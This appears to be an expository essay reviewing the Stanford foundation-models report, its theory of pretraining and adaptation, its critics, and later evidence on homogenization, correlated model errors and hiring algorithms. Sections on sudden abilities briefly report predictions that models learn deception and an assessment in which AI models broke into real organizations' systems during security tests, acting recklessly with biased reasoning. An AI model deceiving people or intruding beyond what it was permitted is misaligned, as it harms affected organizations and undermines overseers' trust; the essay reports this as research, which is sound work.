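
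Weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training, can also reverse the ranking. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model had its lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088, with a weight decay of 0.1. Models trained with weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064, but did noticeably better than the first on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

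The training recipes in these comparisons differ in more than sharpness. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a short training phase explicitly favoured flat solutions. This phase made a 1-billion-parameter model more robust to fine-tuning on three datasets, two of them mathematical, but didn't reduce forgetting when the model was fine-tuned on a fourth, about music. So flatness seems to be part of the cause, but not for every task.

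The same pretrained model can also look more or less damaged depending on how engineers adapt it. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that overtrained models degraded less when training switched gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, or kept mixing in some pretraining examples.

The loss is still a useful guide in general. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which downstream performance depended largely on the loss, rather than on model size or computing power, and the loss reliably predicted average error over many tasks. The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Models trained on very different budgets have very different losses, and those with lower loss usually adapt better. In the weight-decay experiment, the losses differed by less than 4%, so other properties could more easily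 decide the ranking. The same paper proposes testing the flatness explanation by comparing models with equal loss and the same learning rate and batch size. The explanation fails if the trace of the Hessian doesn't help to rank them.

### Coverage instead of average loss

The average loss may be the wrong quantity. The theory section allowed theorists to substitute another, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) do so in *The Coverage Principle* for Best-of-N sampling, a kind of adaptation that the section didn't discuss. In this method, a model produces N answers to a question and a checker picks the best. How well this works also strongly indicates how well the model will do after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

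For Best-of-N, a model needs to give good answers a reasonable probability, even if it rarely produces them on the first try. Let π(y|x) be the probability of answer y to question x in the pretraining data, and π̂(y|x) the model's own probability. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

when x and y come from the data. It measures how often the model makes an answer at least N times too rare, so lower is better. The pretraining loss depends on the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, and an average can hide a few very bad cases.

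An invented example makes the difference concrete. Each question has one right answer, which the data always give.

| | Steady model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 5% on every question | 90% on nine questions in ten, one in a million on the rest |
| Average loss per answer | 3.00 | 1.48 |
| Cov_100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Success with 1 try | 5% | 81% |
| Success with 100 tries | 99.4% | 90.0% |

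The patchy model has half the loss and does far better with one try, but worse with a hundred. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on a graph reasoning task. The models' distance from the true distribution, which is the part of the loss that training can reduce, kept shrinking, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than that distance did.

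Their main theorem explains why ordinary pretraining nevertheless tends to produce good coverage. If π̂ is the model in a given class that best fits n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constant factors,

Cov_N ≤ (1/log N) · min over ε of {log M(ε)/n + ε} + {log M(c·log N) + log(1/δ)}/n

M(ε) is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within ε in log-probability, and c is a constant. Neither term depends explicitly on the length of the answers, whereas a bound based on the loss would predict that the number of tries must grow exponentially with length, because errors add up over a long answer. The proof works because a model that gives a training example a probability N times too low adds log N to its loss on that example. A model that did so often would fit the data badly, so pretraining wouldn't select it.

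So the answer to a version of the report's question is yes, provided that the class of models contains the true distribution, the pretraining data already includes good answers to the task, and training finds the best fit. The training algorithm matters here as well. For simple linear models, Chen and colleagues proved that one pass of standard stochastic gradient descent can give coverage that gets worse with length, and that rescaling the gradients fixes this. Engineers can't measure coverage directly on natural text because they don't know the true probabilities, so Chen and colleagues propose choosing between saved versions of a model with a tournament that uses measurable substitutes.

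### In-context learning

For in-context learning, which the framework leaves out, Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma proposed an explanation in 2021. They assumed that each pretraining document has a hidden theme, or concept, which affects all of its text, so a model must infer the concept from the earlier text to predict the next token well. The examples in a prompt are then evidence about a concept, and the model continues the prompt as if by Bayesian inference. As *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) describes it, they showed this for transformers trained on text from mixtures of hidden Markov models. The main rival account is that a transformer runs a learning algorithm internally. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), researchers found that transformers trained on linear regression problems closely match gradient descent or ridge regression, and that each attention layer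 can perform one step of gradient descent. Both accounts can be true, because the first is about which answer the model reaches and the second is about how it computes that answer. Ridge regression, for example, gives exactly the Bayesian answer when the unknown weights and the noise have suitable normal distributions. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) connects the accounts by showing that deep transformers can carry out inference in adaptive steps, layer by layer, and aren't limited to gradient descent. But a transformer that can run a learning algorithm may still give answers that differ numerically from the Bayesian ones, or choose wrongly between different types of explanation. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* tests the ability to choose between explanations, using artificial problems with a known exact answer. Most of this evidence comes from models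 trained on artificial tasks, and Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, still list in-context learning among the phenomena of large language models that are hard to explain with a single theory. Pretraining loss alone doesn't determine how well a model learns in context either, since Xie and his co-authors observed in 2021 that larger models were better at it than smaller ones with a similar loss.

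## The report's account of risk and its critics

Theorists can't yet predict which abilities and flaws a pretrained model will have. Bommasani, Liang and their coauthors treat this ignorance as a risk in itself, because so many products may depend on the same model.

### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues call behaviour emergent when it arises from training and nobody explicitly builds it in. In their account, emergence has increased over thirty years. With machine learning, engineers stopped specifying how to do a task and let an algorithm infer it from examples. With deep learning, they also stopped designing the features by hand. With foundation models, whole abilities such as in-context learning appeared unplanned. Liang told Axios in *AI's shaky foundations* (2021) that builders collect a great deal of data, train a huge model "and then you go in and discover what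 it can do".

Homogenization grew over the same period, as many applications came to share a learning algorithm, then a network design, and finally the trained model itself. One improvement to BERT could benefit nearly every language system built on it, but a flaw could spread just as widely.

The danger arises when a widely used model has flaws that are hard to foresee, because many products may already contain a flaw by the time anybody finds it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call "derisking" the central challenge in developing foundation models further. They write that adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw. That describes what happens if nobody intervenes, but it is too strong as a general claim, because they also say that filters and other precautions can make a flawed model tolerable in a finished product.

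The report's safety section describes two ways in which more advanced models might contribute to a catastrophe, though it says current models may be far from posing such risks. One is correlated failure. Suppose a power grid has two safeguards that each fail in 1% of emergencies. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 emergencies. If they rely on the same model and fail on the same inputs, both fail together once in 100 emergencies. The section's own examples are weapons, critical infrastructure and models on which much of the economy depends.

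The other risk is misspecified goals. Recommender systems that maximize clicks or viewing time can already contribute to polarization and media addiction. A foundation model can adapt to the many smaller problems involved in raising profit or GDP, so an institution could use one to raise these measures much more effectively, to the detriment of whatever they leave out.

Bommasani and colleagues cite the theory section (4.10), along with those on evaluation and interpretability, in explaining why foundation models are hard to understand. Better theory would thus reduce the risk, but section 4.10 could supply only part of what they need, because its losses are averages, which can hide serious failures on rare inputs. The section suggests that its framework could also help with robustness and security, but doesn't develop the idea.

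### The name

Much of the early criticism was about the term "foundation model". Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley computer vision researcher who sat on the panel in the same workshop session as Ma's talk, said, "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever."

Malik, in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, objected more narrowly to treating language models as a template for all AI research. Malik holds that intelligence develops through sensing and acting in a physical world, which a model trained only on text has never done. Malik still liked the approach of training a large general model and fine-tuning it, and had helped to pioneer it for images in 2014.

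Bommasani and Liang replied in Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021) that they didn't regard these models as the foundation of AI and had avoided the word "foundational" for that reason. They also pointed out that some foundation models learn from more than text, such as CLIP, trained on images with captions, and MERLOT, trained on YouTube videos with transcribed speech. These examples answer the charge that the models have no link to the physical world, but they don't fully answer Malik, because a model that learns from video still doesn't act in the world.

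The center had chosen the name after weeks of debate and a tournament among candidates including "base model", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". Outside researchers soon criticized it. In a discussion published by AIhub (2021), Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called the models "foundations of sand" that fake common sense statistically, and Carles Sierra said that engineers need components that behave predictably. Liang had also called the foundations shaky, so the dispute was less about the models than about whether they suited such a grand name.

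Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute had a different worry, telling Tech Brew that large language models already had a name and that a new one would cut them off from earlier criticism. Anyone searching for "foundation model" would miss the story of Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired as co-leader of its AI ethics team in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models. Bommasani and Liang accepted that this could happen, but replied that the term also covers models of images, code and proteins. They argued that the word "foundation" makes existing criticisms more serious, because it shows how much depends on the models.

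### Reliability

In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis argued that foundation models lack the near-perfect reliability that makes it possible to write a word processor on top of an operating system. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". When they gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had added a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice, the model continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die.

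They also wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had "no natural way to interface with databases". They doubted that such a model could convert 1,256 Indian rupees to Danish kroner, which Siri did by looking up the exchange rate and multiplying.

The point about databases was already doubtful in 2021. Bommasani and colleagues describe several models, including REALM and RAG, that search an external collection of text passages before answering. Engineers can update the information these models use by replacing a passage. GPT-3's arithmetic was indeed poor, but it was also erratic. According to the report's safety section, its addition improved dramatically when the numbers contained commas.

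Neither claim is true of the leading systems of 2026. They alternate between reasoning and calls to software tools, and Anthropic has run them on single tasks for 10 to 34 hours. A model that can run code can query a database and multiply exactly. It still needs surrounding software to do this, which fits the report's description of a foundation model as one component of a larger system. Marcus and Davis's specific examples are therefore out of date, but current systems still do not meet their demand for near-perfect reliability.

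### Sudden new abilities

Most critics thought the report promised too much, but Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, argued in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* that it identified the right themes and did not work out their consequences. He also argued that the report's definition of emergence better fits a self-organizing system. He defines emergence as a change in kind that results from a change in quantity, as when ice melts.

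The choice of definition affects what people should expect. Behaviour that nobody built in could still develop slowly and visibly, but if it appears at a threshold, tests on today's models may give little warning. Steinhardt cited GPT-3's arithmetic, which emerged over a thirtyfold increase in model size, and predicted from it that risky abilities such as hacking could arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare. Steinhardt also expected deception to emerge as models got better at planning and more aware of their surroundings, partly because training on human ratings can reward it.

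In Steinhardt's account, new abilities had taken between six months and five years to become common, while institutions often need years or decades to respond. Homogenization makes this worse, because a widely shared model is hard to replace.

Bommasani and Liang didn't address this argument in their reply, but the report's safety section does warn that models may learn deception from human data, or develop it when many agents train together in a simulated world. It also says that nobody could confidently rule out a dangerous ability, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does and there are too many possible prompts to test. Steinhardt mainly adds the argument about speed.

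Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents support the prediction that models would become able to hack, but not that this ability would emerge suddenly. The evidence on deception is weaker. Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning but no attempt to conceal evidence, although there were faint signs that one model's statements didn't match its internal state.

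### Attention and power

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, feared that exaggerated claims for foundation models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. Malik similarly argued that the field tends to overinvest in its current methods and that universities should back many different ideas. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" because it presupposed that any future AI would need these models. Margaret Mitchell, then at the AI company Hugging Face, gave a workshop keynote titled "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI".

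Bommasani and Liang answered that work on foundation models need not displace other work, and that many of the center's members did unrelated or even contradictory research. This is a weak reply to Bender, because money and researchers' time are limited even when the ideas are compatible. They were more convincing when they wrote that the current course was not inevitable and that the field needed significant change, including less concentration of power in large technology companies.

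The report openly discusses that concentration, predicting that the cost of building foundation models will keep rising until even startups struggle to compete. It proposes publicly funded computing, on the model of the Hubble Space Telescope. Whittaker objected that wider access to computing could also strengthen the few companies that control it. Bender asked whether "Don't" was a possible answer. Bommasani and colleagues accept that answer for particular uses, since they want universities to help decide where to prohibit a practice outright. But they mostly discuss how to develop the models responsibly, and say much less about whether to develop them at all.

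### Two criticisms of the theory

Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on probability and causal reasoning, asked on Twitter what scientific principle lets foundation models escape the theoretical limits of learning from data alone. Section 4.10 doesn't answer his question.

Two different causal explanations can fit exactly the same data. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, so a model trained on past readings can forecast storms well, but the readings alone don't show whether pushing the needle down by hand would cause a storm. In the framework of section 4.10, the pretraining loss and the minimal adaptation loss are both averages over data, so they can't distinguish two explanations that imply the same data for both phases.

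The theorems behind the section are also subject to these limits. They reach conclusions about new tasks by adding assumptions, for example that images of the same class form a well-connected graph. Bommasani and Liang suggested combining foundation models with causal networks and other methods that impose structure from the top down. The foundation model would quickly propose answers to help the slower method. This is a sensible research plan, but in suggesting it they concede that learning from data may not be enough.

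The other criticism, from Marcus and Davis, is that the report never mentions overfitting, which they call one of the most pervasive problems in machine learning. The current version of the theory section doesn't use the word, but it does include the idea, since inequality (6) has an explicit term for generalization error.

Marcus and Davis define overfitting more broadly, as memorizing superficial patterns instead of the underlying regularities. Suppose a model recognizes cows by the grass around them. If nearly all cows in the wider population of photographs also stand on grass, the generalization error will be small, and the fault will show only when someone tests the model on a cow on a beach. The term in inequality (6) does not capture this failure. The report treats it as a robustness problem and covers it in a separate section, so the omission is less serious than Marcus and Davis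 suggest.

### Evidence on shared failures

In 2021 the argument about homogenization was mostly a forecast. Five years later, Bommasani and Liang helped test a version of it on real hiring decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

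Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. On average, the classifier did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Employers were very likely to reject those applicants without a person looking at them.

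The researchers wanted to know how often one person failed everywhere. As a baseline, they calculated what would happen if the decisions were independent. For k positions with recommendation rates s₁ to s_k, the chance of no recommendation at all would be

P(0) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

If rejections were independent and happened at the average rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would receive no recommendation. The actual figure was 10%, and for people who applied to ten positions it was 4%. The observed rate was higher than independence would predict for every number of applications.

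The team also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. None of the 939 people with usable results failed on all of them, and even the least successful got recommendations from 52. But when the team simulated people applying more widely than they really had, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

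Combining all positions also hid racial disparities. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap within the usual American guideline that a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But 10.62% of individual positions fell short of that guideline for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and these positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications.

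It is harder to say how much of the repeated rejection comes from sharing a vendor. Some applicants may suit fewer jobs, in which case independent employers would also tend to reject the same people. For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, and found that rejections matched the independent baseline. But those applicants were fictitious, and the experimenters had made their résumés about equally appealing, which removed much of the variation in quality that real employers would respond to. The hiring study acknowledges that it had no separate measure of applicants' quality.

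The pymetrics classifiers aren't foundation models either. Different employers usually had different classifiers, although 42 models served positions at more than one company. They all shared a vendor, a training method and each applicant's stored game results. The study is therefore evidence that common components can link decisions, but it doesn't show defects passing from one pretrained model to others.

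Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied language models directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models gave the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

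Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The practical effects are still large. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some agreement was appropriate, since all the firms had the same job description. Shared errors also distort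 testing, because a model that grades other models marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake. It therefore tends to overrate models weaker than itself.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These figures overstate the problem, because all three models were scored against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any defect. A comparison with independent human forecasters would be more informative.

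In discussing homogenization, Bommasani and colleagues worried mainly about products built on the same model. The language-model results suggest that models different companies train separately also fail in similar ways, perhaps because they learn from much of the same internet text. Switching suppliers may therefore protect a customer less than expected.

Whether this is harmful depends on the use. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a single hiring algorithm need not leave more people unemployed. If 90 firms each hire a different person from a pool of 100 candidates, ten people are not hired whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The algorithm affects which ten. Discrimination may also be easier to find in one shared ranking than in 90 different ones. They take the loss of information when firms stop combining independent judgements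 more seriously, though a single system that pools several algorithms could in principle recover it.

Their argument works because the number of jobs is fixed, but the number of failures in a power grid is not. A second safeguard in a grid is useful only if it works when the first fails. The case against homogenization is therefore stronger for the catastrophic failures in the report's safety section than for hiring, but the evidence is weaker, since none of these studies traces a defect from one foundation model into critical systems.

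### The term in law

The term "foundation model" has outlasted the dispute over it, at least in California. SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most powerful AI models, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
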